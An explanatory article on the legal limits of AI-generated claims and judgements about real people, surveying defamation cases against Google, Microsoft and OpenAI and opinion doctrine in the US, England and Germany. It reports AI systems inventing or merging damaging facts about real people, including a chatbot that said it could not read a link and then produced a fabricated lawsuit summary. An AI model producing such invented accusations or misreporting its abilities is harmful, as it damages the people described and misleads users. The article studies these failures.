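# Legal and ethical limits on AI-generated judgements about real living people

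## How an AI system comes to make a claim about a real person

People ask AI systems about job applicants, landlords, politicians and themselves. The systems reply with fluent descriptions that often judge the person, and some of these replies are false. Chatbots such as ChatGPT do this in conversation, while search engines do it in machine-written summaries (Google's are called AI Overviews) above their ordinary results. Courts, regulators and the companies that build the systems have had to work out what limits apply. Some limits concern *evaluative claims*, which judge a person (as honest, dangerous or brilliant, for example) rather than only reporting an event. Others concern *defamation*, a false statement about an identifiable person that is communicated to someone else and harms the person's reputation. Libel is defamation in written form.

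With a traditional search engine, readers opened several pages, saw who had written each and decided what to believe. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Brave have all begun to do that work themselves and give a finished answer. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* reported in December 2025 that traditional engines still handled more than 90% of consumer search, but that people were turning more often to tools that give a single answer. A single answer makes it harder to judge claims about a real person, because the reader cannot easily tell which sentences came from a newspaper and which have no source.

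### From the question to the answer

James Keene's dispute with Google is a good case to follow step by step. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), by the law professor Eugene Volokh, reproduces much of the ruling. In 1997 Keene pleaded guilty to conspiracy to distribute drugs and was sentenced to ten years. In exchange for a pardon, he agreed to inform on Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, for the FBI in prison. Hall was then convicted, Keene's own conviction was removed from his record, and Keene wrote a memoir that became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*. According to his complaint, people who searched Google in 2025 for "Jimmy Keene net worth" read that he was serving life without parole for the murders of three women.

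An AI system's claim about a real person begins with the prompt, the text the user types. "Jimmy Keene net worth" assumes that the user means one particular Jimmy Keene and that he is the kind of person whose wealth people write about. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports, from his amended complaint, that Google once responded that the name "refers to a criminal, not a celebrity with a known net worth." Other prompts assume an accusation is true, such as "why did the school fire her?", where the most natural continuation is a reason for the firing. The company running the service also puts its own hidden instructions (the pre-prompt) before the user's words, setting out what sort of answer to give and what to avoid.

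The model then produces its reply one word at a time, predicting what is likely to come next given everything before it. It learned those probabilities from an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. It has no file on Keene to look up. For a head of state, the training text repeats the same facts thousands of times, and the likely words are usually the true ones. For a local builder or a minor author, there may be a handful of mentions or none, and the likely words are then whatever usually follows a name in that kind of sentence. *Defamation in the AI Era*, a memo by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes how models fill these gaps, sometimes with invented facts, sources or whole narratives, in the same confident tone as everything else.

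Many systems try to reduce this through retrieval. Before the model writes, software searches the web for pages that match the query, adds them to the prompt and instructs the model to base its answer on them. This helps, but the search and the summary can both still introduce errors. The search matches words, so it can return pages about a different person with the same name. The model then has to write the summary in new sentences that appear on none of the pages. Each of the four overviews in Keene's original complaint cited and linked to a Wikipedia article that contained none of the false statements. Nobody has publicly explained the error, but the obvious guess is that the model attributed Hall's story to Keene, since any account of one has to mention the other.

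Moody (2026), in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, relays a summary of a Munich court's temporary injunction against Google over AI Overviews that tied two publishers to scams and subscription traps. The court found that the system had mixed in information about other, disreputable companies and drawn connections that none of the linked sources made. A citation beside a sentence is therefore weak evidence that the source supports it. Sadeddine and colleagues add that a system may also cite a page that only cites the original, or a source that does not exist.

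The last step is to warn the reader that the claim may be wrong. Google told the court in Keene's case that every overview carries a notice saying it "may include mistakes." Keene's lawyers replied that they had run test searches and seen no such notice. Judge Thomas Durkin did not resolve the disagreement, because Google had filed a motion to dismiss, an early request to end the suit that the court decides as if the plaintiff's allegations were true.

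### Five kinds of output

AI systems make different kinds of errors about people, and the law treats these errors differently. The simplest is the *fabricated claim*, often called a hallucination, which no source supports. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the first US suit of this type, ChatGPT had generated an accusation of embezzlement against a radio host, though nobody had ever made one.

A *confusion of two people* is different because every fact in it may be true of somebody. The leading example is *Battle v. Microsoft*. Jeffery Battle is an Air Force veteran, businessman and adjunct professor who calls himself the Aerospace Professor. Jeffrey Leon Battle, whose first name is spelled differently, belonged to the "Portland Seven", a group of Americans who tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of September 11, 2001. When people searched for the professor on Microsoft's Bing, the summary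 described his career and continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison." Volokh got the same result when he ran the search himself. In *New Lawsuit Against Bing Based on Allegedly AI-Hallucinated Libelous Statements*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, the law blog he founded, he identified the word "However" as the central problem. A list of search results would have shown the two men separately, but that word presented them as one man, and Volokh knew of no other website that had ever linked them.

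Battle sued in July 2023, without a lawyer. He pleaded libel, negligence, product liability and assault, and according to Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft*, he wanted money and the permanent removal of the false information from Bing. No judge ever decided whether the summary had defamed him. In *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration in October and froze the case, based on Microsoft's terms of service. Battle had opened a Microsoft account in December 2003, and the terms required private arbitration of any dispute about Microsoft's services, including Bing. Microsoft presented evidence that he had clicked to accept the latest version on October 12, 2023, three months into his lawsuit, and he offered nothing to rebut it.

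It is odd that the case ended because of an arbitration clause. Battle complained about what Bing showed to other people who looked him up, and he would have had the same complaint if he had never used a Microsoft product. But then he would not have accepted the clause, and the court would have had to address the question.

A *mischaracterisation* starts from a real source and overstates it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes a case in which, according to the plaintiff, Google's and X's systems reported a regulator's allegation of fraud as a court's finding. Newspapers are often sued over such errors, as Volokh notes, so courts have more experience with them than with wholesale invention. Mischaracterisations are also the hardest of the factual errors for a reader to catch, because the linked document exists and mentions fraud.

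The remaining two kinds contain evaluative claims. In a *judgement resting on facts*, the answer states something as fact and draws a conclusion from it, for example that a council member is unreliable because she missed thirty of forty votes. A reader can check the missed votes and, if they are real, still disagree with the conclusion. *Bare praise or blame* comes without a reason, as in "he is one of the finest surgeons in the state" or "he is a dreadful employer", so a reader has nothing to check.

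Real answers mix these kinds freely. Calling Keene "a criminal, not a celebrity" sounds like a judgement, but readers will infer that he committed crimes and, when the line appears next to a sentence about a life term, that those crimes were very serious.

### Why the answer changes

According to Keene's complaint, the first three overviews about him came from the same search. One listed a life sentence for "multiple convictions", another a life sentence for three murders, and the third only a conviction for drug trafficking. Volokh similarly wrote that Bing merged the two Battles "at least sometimes".

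The answers vary for several reasons. The software usually draws each word partly at random from the likely candidates, and early words constrain later ones. Once it has written "However, Battle", for example, something discreditable is likely to follow. Small changes in the wording of a question can change which pages the search step finds, and the web itself changes from week to week. Earlier exchanges in the same conversation and settings stored with the user's account can affect the answer. Companies also replace their models and edit their hidden instructions without telling the public.

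This makes the error hard for the person described to prove, because an AI answer may exist only on one stranger's screen, whereas anybody can find a copy of a newspaper. If a false sentence turns up in one answer out of fifty, somebody who runs the search twenty times has about a two-in-three chance of never seeing it, and may honestly conclude that the problem is gone. Among ten thousand people who run the same search, around two hundred will read it. Keene could say that relatives, friends and acquaintances had seen two of the overviews, but most people would never learn that anyone had seen a false claim about them. The company's records, if it kept them, could show how often a sentence appeared, but a court ordinarily won't order the company to hand them over until the lawsuit is past its early stages.

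A model's claim about a person is also hard to correct. The model has no page that an editor could amend, as an article does, because what it learned is held as probabilities spread over billions of numerical settings. Deleting the original web page does not remove what the model absorbed from it in training. Sadeddine and colleagues describe research on "knowledge editing", which aims to remove particular information without affecting the model's other abilities. A company can also block a query or filter out a sentence, but a filter that catches one wording may miss another.

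Keene says he complained to Google on May 27, 2025, again four days later and again after June 27, and that each time Google apologised and blamed the error on its AI. His amended complaint, filed in October 2026, alleges that an overview still placed him in a North Carolina prison for life on June 15, 2026, and that false statements kept appearing until late September, sixteen months after he first complained. Google had not yet filed a response when Bot Mutiny reported these allegations. If they are true, it was harder to get Google's system to stop producing the false statement than to get Google to accept that it was false.

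### What a person can complain of

Quinn Emanuel divide a US defamation claim into four elements. The defendant must have published the statement, which in defamation law only means communicating it to someone other than its subject. The statement must be a false statement of fact about the plaintiff. The defendant must have been at fault, and the plaintiff's reputation must have suffered.

Fault is the most complicated element of a defamation claim. A private person generally has to show *negligence*, a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would take. A *public figure*, somebody prominent enough in general or on one issue, has to show *actual malice*, which means knowing that the statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Despite the name, actual malice doesn't require ill will. Lawyers developed both standards for human speakers, and according to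 the memo, fault gives plaintiffs in AI cases their greatest difficulty. The parties in these cases usually agree that the statement was false, which is often disputed in suits against newspapers.

The elements of defamation also apply differently to the five kinds of output. Fabricated claims, confusions and mischaracterisations all assert facts that a court can find false. Whether a judgement based on facts is defamatory depends largely on whether those facts are true and whether the answer discloses them. Bare blame is often mere opinion. Bare praise, even when undeserved, is not defamatory because it does not harm the person's reputation.

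Data-protection law, especially the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, gives people control over information about themselves, including the power to have it corrected, whether or not it damages their reputation. The right of publicity, which many US states recognise, lets people control the commercial use of their name, image or voice, so even a flattering and accurate portrayal can infringe it.

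Few defamation claims over AI output have reached US courts so far. When Battle sued in July 2023, Volokh knew of only one earlier case, Walters's. By November 2025, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *tracker of tort lawsuits v ai companies* (2025) listed six: three against Google and one each against Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Volokh Conspiracy counted the eighth and ninth in June 2026, and Reason's *Large Libel Models*, the running list of Volokh's posts on the subject, gives no higher number after that. These totals depend on which claims are included. A January 2026 class action against xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, also pleads defamation, but over sexualised images that Grok made from a woman's photographs, not text. The totals also omit people who complained to a company and got the answer fixed, who gave up, or who never found out what the system was telling others about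 them.

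## When a judgement counts as a statement of fact

A company sued for defamation over an AI answer can argue that the statement was only an opinion. Courts protect opinions because people must be free to criticise one another, and because nobody can prove that a surgeon is or isn't "dreadful". But many sentences that sound like opinions contain a factual claim, and American, English and continental European courts have each developed a way of identifying it.

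These tests all assume a speaker who has learned some facts and formed a view of them, which does not describe an AI system well. Courts have barely begun to apply the tests to AI output, so most of the guidance comes from cases about newspapers, television and tweets.

### The American test: could somebody prove it false?

American courts still rely on *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal*, a 1990 U.S. Supreme Court decision. In 1974 a brawl at a high school wrestling match in Ohio injured several people. The state athletic association put one team on probation after a hearing at which its coach, Michael Milkovich, testified. Parents and wrestlers sued, Milkovich testified again, and the judge overturned the probation. The next day Theodore Diadiun, a newspaper columnist who had watched both the match and the association's hearing, wrote that anyone who was at the match "knows in his heart" that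 Milkovich had lied under oath.

Ohio's highest court had classed the column as opinion, partly because it ran under the heading "TD Says" and partly because it appeared on the sports page, where readers expect exaggeration. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution contains no separate exemption for opinion, because opinions often imply facts. Somebody who says "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies that he knows of something untrue that Jones said, and this can hurt Jones as much as calling him a liar outright. The court asked whether a reasonable person could take Diadiun's words to assert that Milkovich had committed perjury, and whether that assertion could be proved true or false. It answered yes to both. A court could test the assertion by comparing what Milkovich told the association with what he told the judge.

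This test protects two kinds of statement. The first has no factual content that anyone could disprove, such as the court's example of a complaint that a mayor shows "abysmal ignorance" by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin. The second is language that no reasonable reader would take literally. In an earlier case, a newspaper had reported that people called a property developer's negotiating position "blackmail", and the court thought that even a careless reader would recognise the word as a vigorous insult.

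In *Milkovich*, the Supreme Court said that an opinion may imply something false even when the speaker states the facts behind it, if those facts are wrong or incomplete or the speaker's assessment of them is mistaken. This limits the rule lawyers often draw from the case law, that an opinion is safe if the speaker discloses the true facts behind it, because readers can then judge for themselves. An opinion with no stated facts may suggest that the speaker knows something damaging and hasn't disclosed it. In *Demystifying the Law on Opinion*, the media lawyers Counts and Argentieri treat the central question after *Milkovich* as whether a reasonable reader would take the words to imply a defamatory fact, or knowledge of one.

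Provability works much the same way for AI output as for a newspaper. A claim that eleven patients sued a surgeon can be checked whoever wrote it. Context is harder to assess. Diadiun's readers could tell from his name, his photograph and the sports page that the writer had strong feelings. An AI answer usually reads like an encyclopaedia entry and responds to a request for information, so the reader has little reason to discount it. There are exceptions, such as when a user asks a chatbot for an insulting comic speech about a senator. Readers may also assume that the system draws on far more than it quotes, and so believe that even a bare verdict rests on a lot of evidence. A company would reply that people now know how unreliable these tools are. Surveys could help to settle this disagreement about what readers actually think.

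In a footnote to *Milkovich*, the court reserved judgement on whether a plaintiff must always be able to prove falsity when the defendant is not part of the media. Nobody has settled whether a chatbot company counts as "media". The rule also covers only matters of public concern, which many questions about landlords and ex-employees are not. Liability for answers to such questions may therefore depend more on state law.

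The other footnote deals with sincerity. "I think Jones lied" can be false because Jones did not lie or because the speaker does not really think he did. Only the first would ordinarily support a lawsuit, though a speaker's insincerity can help to prove actual malice. Under American law, it therefore matters little whether anyone holds the opinion, and a company is no worse off just because its model has no view of the surgeon.

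### What "lied" asserts

In *Newsom v. Fox News Network* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court applied the American test to a single word. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, spoke to President Trump by telephone for about sixteen minutes late on June 6, 2025. Four days later a reporter asked Trump when they had last spoken, and he answered "A day ago." Newsom wrote on X that there had been no call, "Not even a voicemail." Trump then gave a Fox News host a screenshot of his call log showing the earlier call.

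That evening another Fox host, Jesse Watters, played the clip of Trump's answer with the words "A day ago" cut out. He described the call log and asked why Newsom would lie. The on-screen caption read "Gavin Lied About Trump's Call."

Fox argued that Watters had only asked rhetorical questions, that viewers of a talk show expect an opinionated host, and that he had disclosed the facts behind his view. Judge Lugg, applying California law, refused to dismiss the case on April 30, 2026. Fox had labelled the item a "Fox News Alert", and courts tend to read a headline over a news story as a factual claim. The disclosure was also incomplete, because Fox had left out the phrase "A day ago", which explained what Newsom was denying. Viewers saw a governor deny a conversation that the log proved, when they could have seen a dispute about the date of a call.

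Saying that someone lied means claiming that their statement was false and that they knew it was. Courts routinely decide what people knew, even though knowledge can't be observed directly. Watters seems to have understood lying this way, since in July he told viewers that Newsom "didn't deceive anybody on purpose" and so had not lied.

The decision only required Newsom to show that it was "reasonably conceivable" that he could win, which is a low bar, and a jury might later side with Fox. Its treatment of incomplete facts is still closely relevant to AI answers. If the search step retrieves a passage that stops before "A day ago", the model will have good textual grounds for writing that Newsom denied a call that took place, even if nobody has edited the passage. Phrasing the accusation as a question, or adding "some say", would not obviously help.

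### England: somebody has to hold the opinion

In England a defendant can rely on the defence of honest opinion under section 3 of the *Defamation Act 2013*. The defendant must show that the statement was one of opinion, that it indicated at least in general terms what the opinion was based on, and that an honest person could have held the opinion based on any fact that existed at the time or on certain legally privileged statements. The defence fails if the claimant proves that the defendant did not hold the opinion.

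Under the official notes to the Act, courts go by how an ordinary person would understand the words, and an inference of fact counts as opinion. Diadiun might therefore have done better in England, provided that readers recognised his accusation as a conclusion drawn from what he saw. *Take 10* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm RPC, describes an example from July 2026, when the Court of Appeal dismissed an appeal by the businessman Dale Vince over a tweet by the politician Richard Tice. The trial judge had held that the tweet meant that Vince "supports the murderous and antisemitic terrorist organisation Hamas", and that this was an opinion.

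The opinion can also be a very bad one, as the Court of Appeal confirmed four weeks later in *Bridgen v Hancock* (2026). In January 2023 Andrew Bridgen, then an MP, tweeted an article about adverse reactions to Covid vaccines and quoted a cardiologist who called this "the biggest crime against humanity since the Holocaust". Matt Hancock, the former health secretary, condemned in a tweet the "anti-semitic, anti-vax, anti-scientific conspiracy theories spouted by a sitting MP". Bridgen sued over the word "anti-semitic". The High Court judge held that Hancock's tweet stated only one fact, that an MP had said something about vaccination that morning, and that the rest was opinion. But she wanted a trial on whether an honest person could hold that opinion and whether Hancock did.

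Lord Justice Warby saw no need for a trial, and Hancock won. An opinion may be unfair, unreasonable or even irrational and still be protected as honest opinion, and older judgments extend the protection to "the crank". Judges ask whether an honest person who knew the relevant facts could have held the opinion. They don't take evidence of what other people thought, so a letter in which 26 Jewish doctors and scientists argued that Bridgen's tweet was not antisemitic was inadmissible.

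An AI judgement could meet all three conditions fairly easily if its facts were right. "She missed thirty of forty votes and is unreliable" is recognisable as an opinion, states its basis, and is a view an honest person could hold. "She is unreliable" on its own would probably fail because it gives no basis, though a link beside the sentence might supply one.

The defence fails if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold the opinion. Bridgen had argued, among other things, that Hancock was reckless about whether his opinion was true. Warby answered that nobody can be reckless about having an opinion: "One either holds it or one does not." When a chatbot calls a surgeon careless, it is hard to identify anyone who holds that opinion. English law does not treat the model as a person, and the company's staff have never heard of the surgeon. The law firm CMS's note on the case, *Disagreement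 is not dishonesty*, concludes that claimants will need positive evidence that the defendant did not hold the opinion. A claimant could easily get that evidence from an AI company's own account of how its system works. Read literally, the Act would then deny the company the defence for every damaging judgement its system generates, however sensible.

Section 3(6) of the *Defamation Act 2013* covers defendants who publish someone else's opinion, such as a newspaper that runs a guest column. They lose the defence if they knew or ought to have known that the author did not hold the opinion. The author has to be a "person", so the provision does not seem to fit a model. If a judge applied it to one anyway, the company would have to argue that its model believed the surgeon was careless, which few companies would want to do.

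The company has a better argument, based on Warby's judgment. He calls subsection 5 the "Dishonesty Disqualification" and writes that a claimant must prove a dishonest state of mind to a standard akin to fraud, though he allows that there may be exceptions. Nobody at the company claimed to hold a view they didn't hold. A judge could decide that Parliament was aiming at insincere speakers and that the subsection doesn't cover a machine's output. However, the defence exists to protect people's freedom to comment, and a company that had no comment to make has a weak claim to it.

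English courts do not appear to have faced the question yet. A user who believes a chatbot's verdict and repeats it as his own would hold that opinion, and so might have a defence that the company lacks.

### Germany and Strasbourg: facts, value judgements and a balance

In most of Europe the starting point is Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The leading case is *Lingens v. Austria*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1986. The journalist Peter Michael Lingens had accused the Austrian chancellor Bruno Kreisky of "the basest opportunism" and called his behaviour immoral and undignified. Austrian courts fined Lingens because he could not prove that these descriptions were true. The European Court held that this violated his freedom of expression. It reasoned that a state cannot require critics to prove their value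 judgements because, unlike facts, value judgements cannot be proved.

The court later accepted, in *De Haes and Gijsels v. Belgium* (1997), that even a value judgement may be excessive if it has no factual basis.

German courts also distinguish factual claims, which evidence can confirm or refute, from opinions, in which the speaker takes a position. If a sentence mixes the two, judges ask which element dominates. Even if they classify it as an opinion, they weigh the speaker's freedom of expression against the other person's personality rights, and the speaker usually loses if the opinion has a false factual core. According to the headnote to LG München I (2026), the Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews, a search company can be liable for untrue factual claims and also for impermissible opinions.

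The approach under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights depends less than English law does on whether anybody sincerely holds the view. The absence of a human speaker would matter when a court weighs freedom of expression against the person's reputation. A journalist who attacks a chancellor has a strong personal interest in being allowed to speak. A company whose software has called a surgeon careless has a weaker one, though it can point out that Article 10 also protects its users' right to receive information.

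### One surgeon, five sentences

In this hypothetical example, one patient sued a surgeon, Dr Marrable, years ago and dropped the case. No hospital, regulator or website has ever given her a safety score. A user asks a chatbot whether to have an operation with her, and the answer contains the five sentences below. The entries are predictions, because courts have not ruled on AI sentences quite like these.

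| The sentence | United States | England | Germany and Strasbourg |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eleven patients have sued Dr Marrable." | Fact. Court records show one suit, so she can prove it false. | Fact. The company must prove that it is true, and cannot. | A factual claim that evidence refutes. |
| "She is careless." | Probably opinion if it stands alone. After the false lawsuit count, it rests on an invented fact. | Probably opinion. The defence needs a true basis and, read literally, somebody who holds the view. | A value judgement, but one that needs some factual basis. |
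| "She is known for careless work." | Implies a fact: that people familiar with her work think it careless. | Largely fact. Passing on a bad reputation counts as making the accusation. | Probably unlawful. The Munich court banned a similar sentence. |
| "Her safety score is 3 out of 10." | Opinion if somebody rated her. A false statement of fact if readers take it to report a real score. | Possibly opinion, but a bare number indicates no basis. | A value judgement if true facts lie beneath it, and none do. |
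| "I would choose someone else." | Opinion, unless the rest of the answer hints at hidden facts. | Opinion, if it harms her reputation at all. It is unclear who "I" is. | A value judgement, and normally lawful. |

The systems agree about the lawsuit count and nearly agree about the last sentence. They disagree about the middle of the table, which contains most of what people want from such an answer.

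A writer who says that a person is "known for" something is claiming that a reputation exists, which witnesses, reviews and press reports can confirm or refute. Readers will also assume that the person did something to earn it. The phrase needs particular care because it sounds mild, and the writer seems to be passing on what others think without agreeing. English courts have long held that repeating an accusation is no safer than making it.

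The Munich court took a similarly practical view. According to the translation in TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, one Google overview described the publishers as "known for dubious business practices". A second overview mentioned only indications of fraud. In the main publisher's case, the court's order covers the direct claim that the publisher engages in such practices, as well as the hedged claims that it is known for them and that there are indications of them. Google's search box had suggested adding the word "scam" to the publisher's name, so the query already contained the accusation that the overview confirmed.

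AI systems are prone to this phrase because they summarise what many pages contain. It may be a fair summary of opinion about a prime minister, but a system that uses it about Dr Marrable is claiming that opinions exist which nobody has expressed.

### When the reasons are wrong or invented

The central issue in the mischaracterisation suits that Sergii Grybniak filed against Google and X in 2026 is how a judgement changes when the answer attributes it to a court. Grybniak had raised about $600,000 from nearly 200 investors by selling crypto tokens. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, accused him of fraud and of failing to register the sale. A federal judge ruled against him on registration, but found too much in dispute to decide the fraud allegations without a trial. Grybniak then settled without admitting or denying the allegations, agreeing to pay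 a $100,000 penalty and accepting a permanent injunction.

According to his complaints, the AI systems turned this into something worse. One output described him as "legally held responsible for making material misrepresentations", citing federal court rulings. According to X's chatbot, Grok, the SEC had concluded, and a federal court had ruled, that he committed securities fraud. Volokh, writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, thinks the SEC part is true and the court part appears to be wrong.

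If Grok had written that Grybniak's conduct "looks like fraud", and had set out the real history, X could have made a respectable case that this was opinion. Mentioning a court ruling makes that case much weaker, because anyone can check the file to see whether a judge found fraud. X and Google can still argue that the answers were substantially true, because the injunction Grybniak accepted covers parts of a provision that the SEC treats as antifraud law. Grybniak replies that those parts require only negligence, and that no one ever established an intent to deceive. As with Newsom's telephone call, the dispute is over what an ordinary reader would conclude, and "a court found fraud" seems to leave a much worse impression than "he settled with the regulator".

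The Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google* (2026) lists 22 statements by Google's AI tools that Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, says are false. In the eleventh, dated August 19, 2025, the system described him as an unacceptable level of risk to children because of his "confirmed criminal record". He says that the record does not exist, and Google does not contend that any of the 22 statements is true.

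How much risk is acceptable is a matter of judgement that no evidence could settle. If the criminal record were real and relevant, an American court would probably treat the conclusion as protected opinion, however harsh. Because the stated record is false, *Milkovich* suggests the conclusion would not be protected. A German court would find that the value judgement has an untrue factual core.

In England, section 3 allows a defendant to rely on "any fact" that existed at the time, and Warby stressed in *Bridgen* that the Act sets no limit on the range of facts. A company might therefore try to defend an AI judgement with true facts that the system never used. But the facts must be capable of supporting the opinion, and in *Riley v Murray* (2022) the Court of Appeal refused the defence to a woman whose harsh opinion of a television presenter rested on a false account of the presenter's tweet.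 An opinion that openly depends on an invented conviction looks much closer to that case than to *Bridgen*.

The Delaware Superior Court did not decide these questions when it refused to dismiss Starbuck's suit against Google in July 2026. Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that an AI output can be defamatory, and argued for dismissal on other grounds.

Giving reasons normally makes an opinion legally safer, since readers can check them. But if an AI system sometimes makes up its reasons, giving them can turn a protected opinion into an actionable one. American law therefore gives developers some incentive to keep their models' criticism vague. It is hard to sue over "a poor choice", but easy to sue over "a poor choice because of her eleven lawsuits" if there was only one. English law discourages vagueness by requiring an opinion to indicate its basis. On this point the English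 rule is better for readers, because someone can at least find out that a stated reason is false.

### Scores and ratings

American courts have been lenient toward companies that rate people and businesses. In *Aviation Charter v. ARG/US* (2005), a charter airline sued a firm that had given it a poor safety rating, and the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit ruled for the firm. Anyone could check much of the data behind the rating, but the firm had used its own judgement to interpret and weigh that data, so its conclusion could not be proved false. In *Browne v. Avvo* (2007), a federal judge in Seattle dismissed a suit by lawyers against Avvo, a website that scored lawyers from 1 to 10. The judge thought a reasonable visitor would understand the score as Avvo's own assessment, based on its choices about what should count.

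Part of this reasoning also applies to a model. There is no true number for Dr Marrable's safety that a court could compare with the 3 to show that it is wrong. If provability were the only test, a chatbot's score would be as legally safe as one from Avvo.

Whether the ratings cases apply also depends on how the number was produced. Both companies applied a method to information about the person or business they were rating. A developer could build something similar for surgeons, with published criteria, checked data and a model that applies the criteria to each surgeon, and the ratings cases would then fit well. A general chatbot that answers a casual question with "3 out of 10" may have no method at all, and might give a second user a 6.

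Wording also affects whether a score counts as a statement of fact. "I'd give her 3 out of 10" sounds like a personal impression, while "Her safety score is 3 out of 10" suggests that somebody counted her complications and compared them with other surgeons'. If nobody did, the sentence implies a false fact, which can be grounds for a defamation suit under *Milkovich*. Attributing the score to a body that never issued it is fabrication. The ratings cases protect the judgement but not false data behind it, so expressing a judgement based on eleven imaginary lawsuits as a number gives it little extra protection.

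Outside the United States, a score gets no special treatment. An English defendant would have to satisfy section 3 of the Defamation Act 2013, which raises the difficult question of who holds the opinion that the score expresses. In 2011 the German Federal Court of Justice treated a credit agency's rating of a company as an opinion, but only where the underlying facts were true. Data-protection and credit-reporting law may also impose duties on a company that scores people, even if a defamation court treats the score as an opinion.

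Dr Marrable's lawyers could gather evidence by asking the chatbot the same question a hundred times. If the scores ranged from 2 to 9, they could argue that the score was never based on an assessment. The company could use the same answers to argue that no sensible person would treat the score as a fact, although the patient who asked once and saw only the 3 had no way of knowing that the scores varied.

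## Whether a warning about errors protects the developer

The argument that no sensible person would treat a chatbot's score as a fact extends easily to everything else a chatbot writes. Developers argue in court that readers who have seen a warning about mistakes cannot take the text as a statement of fact. If courts generally accepted this, almost no defamation claim over AI output could succeed. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the first US court to rule on the argument after the parties had gathered evidence accepted it, but the other facts favoured OpenAI so strongly that it is hard to tell how much the warnings mattered.

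### An invented lawsuit

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio programmes about gun rights. Frederick Riehl is the only person known to have received the false claim about him. Riehl edited the gun-rights website AmmoLand.com, sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF) and had been Walters's friend for more than a decade. On May 3, 2023, SAF sued the attorney general of Washington State, Robert Ferguson, over his office's investigation of the group. Riehl received a press release that linked to the complaint, so he knew roughly what the case was about before he opened ChatGPT.

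OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) sets out the chat logs. Riehl first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT and asked for a summary, which was accurate. He then started a new conversation, pasted only the complaint's web address and asked for a bulleted list of the accusations. His version of ChatGPT had no internet connection, and its training covered little after 2021. ChatGPT first replied that it could not read or retrieve documents, but after several attempts by Riehl it generated a summary anyway.

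*First (?) Libel-by-AI (ChatGPT) Lawsuit Filed* (2023), in The Volokh Conspiracy, excerpts Walters's complaint, which quotes that summary. The summary described a suit by SAF's founder, Alan Gottlieb, against Mark Walters for "defrauding and embezzling funds", and listed Walters as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer. Walters had never held either post, and the real suit had nothing to do with accounts. He did act as a media spokesman for SAF, which may be why his name came up. When Riehl asked for the part of the SAF complaint about Walters, he got a paragraph in convincing legal prose, in which Walters had been treasurer since at least 2012 and had manipulated bank statements to hide his thefts. He then asked for the full text and got an entirely fabricated document with the wrong case number.

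Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the story was false, and he never published it. He and Walters later tried to make ChatGPT repeat the error, and OpenAI said there was no evidence that it ever did. Walters sued in June 2023 without first telling the company about the mistake.

OpenAI had warned Riehl several times. He accepted its terms of use, which covered inaccurate output, when he opened his account in January 2023 and again when he bought a subscription on the day of the chat. A line below the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Riehl had also previously received what he called "flat-out fictional" responses from ChatGPT.

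### Why OpenAI won

Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court in Gwinnett County, Georgia, at first let the case continue. Her January 2024 *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* contains no reasons. On May 19, 2025, after the parties had gathered evidence, she granted OpenAI summary judgment, a ruling without trial. She gave three grounds, each of which would have been enough by itself.

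The first concerned the meaning of the output. In Georgia a statement is defamatory only if somebody could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. Cason considered a reasonable reader "in Riehl's position", with his experience and the warnings he had seen. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, she also relied on two warnings from the conversation itself: ChatGPT's replies that it could not open the link and that it had no information about the period when SAF filed the complaint. She concluded that such a reader would not have believed the output without trying to verify it, and added that Riehl had not believed it.

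The second ground was fault. To prove negligence, Walters had to show what precautions a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have taken and that OpenAI had not taken them. He offered no evidence on either point. His lawyer argued instead that a prudent person would not "unleash a system on the public" that makes up false statements about people, according to the ABA Journal article *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*.

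Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, which applies regardless of how careful the defendant was. Every developer knows that its model will make some mistakes, however much it spends on preventing them, so this knowledge is not evidence of carelessness. When Walters sued, Volokh had made a similar point about actual malice, that a newspaper can know its reporters sometimes get things wrong without knowing that a particular story is false.

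Her reasoning persuasively answers the claim that releasing an imperfect model is negligent in itself, but it does not show that OpenAI took enough care. On that question, Cason had testimony from OpenAI's expert, Christopher Jules White, that the company led the industry in reducing errors. He wrote in his report that it was "nearly impossible" to anticipate every mistake and technically unfeasible to check the accuracy of answers as the model generates them. Walters called no expert to rebut him. An opposing expert might have asked why a system that had just reported being unable to open a document went on to summarise it, and how much it would have cost to prevent that.

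Leading the industry also shows only that a developer does better than its competitors. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that OpenAI is so large that it essentially sets the standard by which courts would judge it, while smaller companies may struggle to keep up. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a negligence case, a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for lacking working radios that could have received storm warnings, although most tug owners did not supply them. The court reasoned that an entire trade may be too slow to adopt a useful precaution. Georgia's test for publishers, however, compares the defendant with other members of its profession, so a plaintiff there might find it harder to argue that the whole profession is careless.

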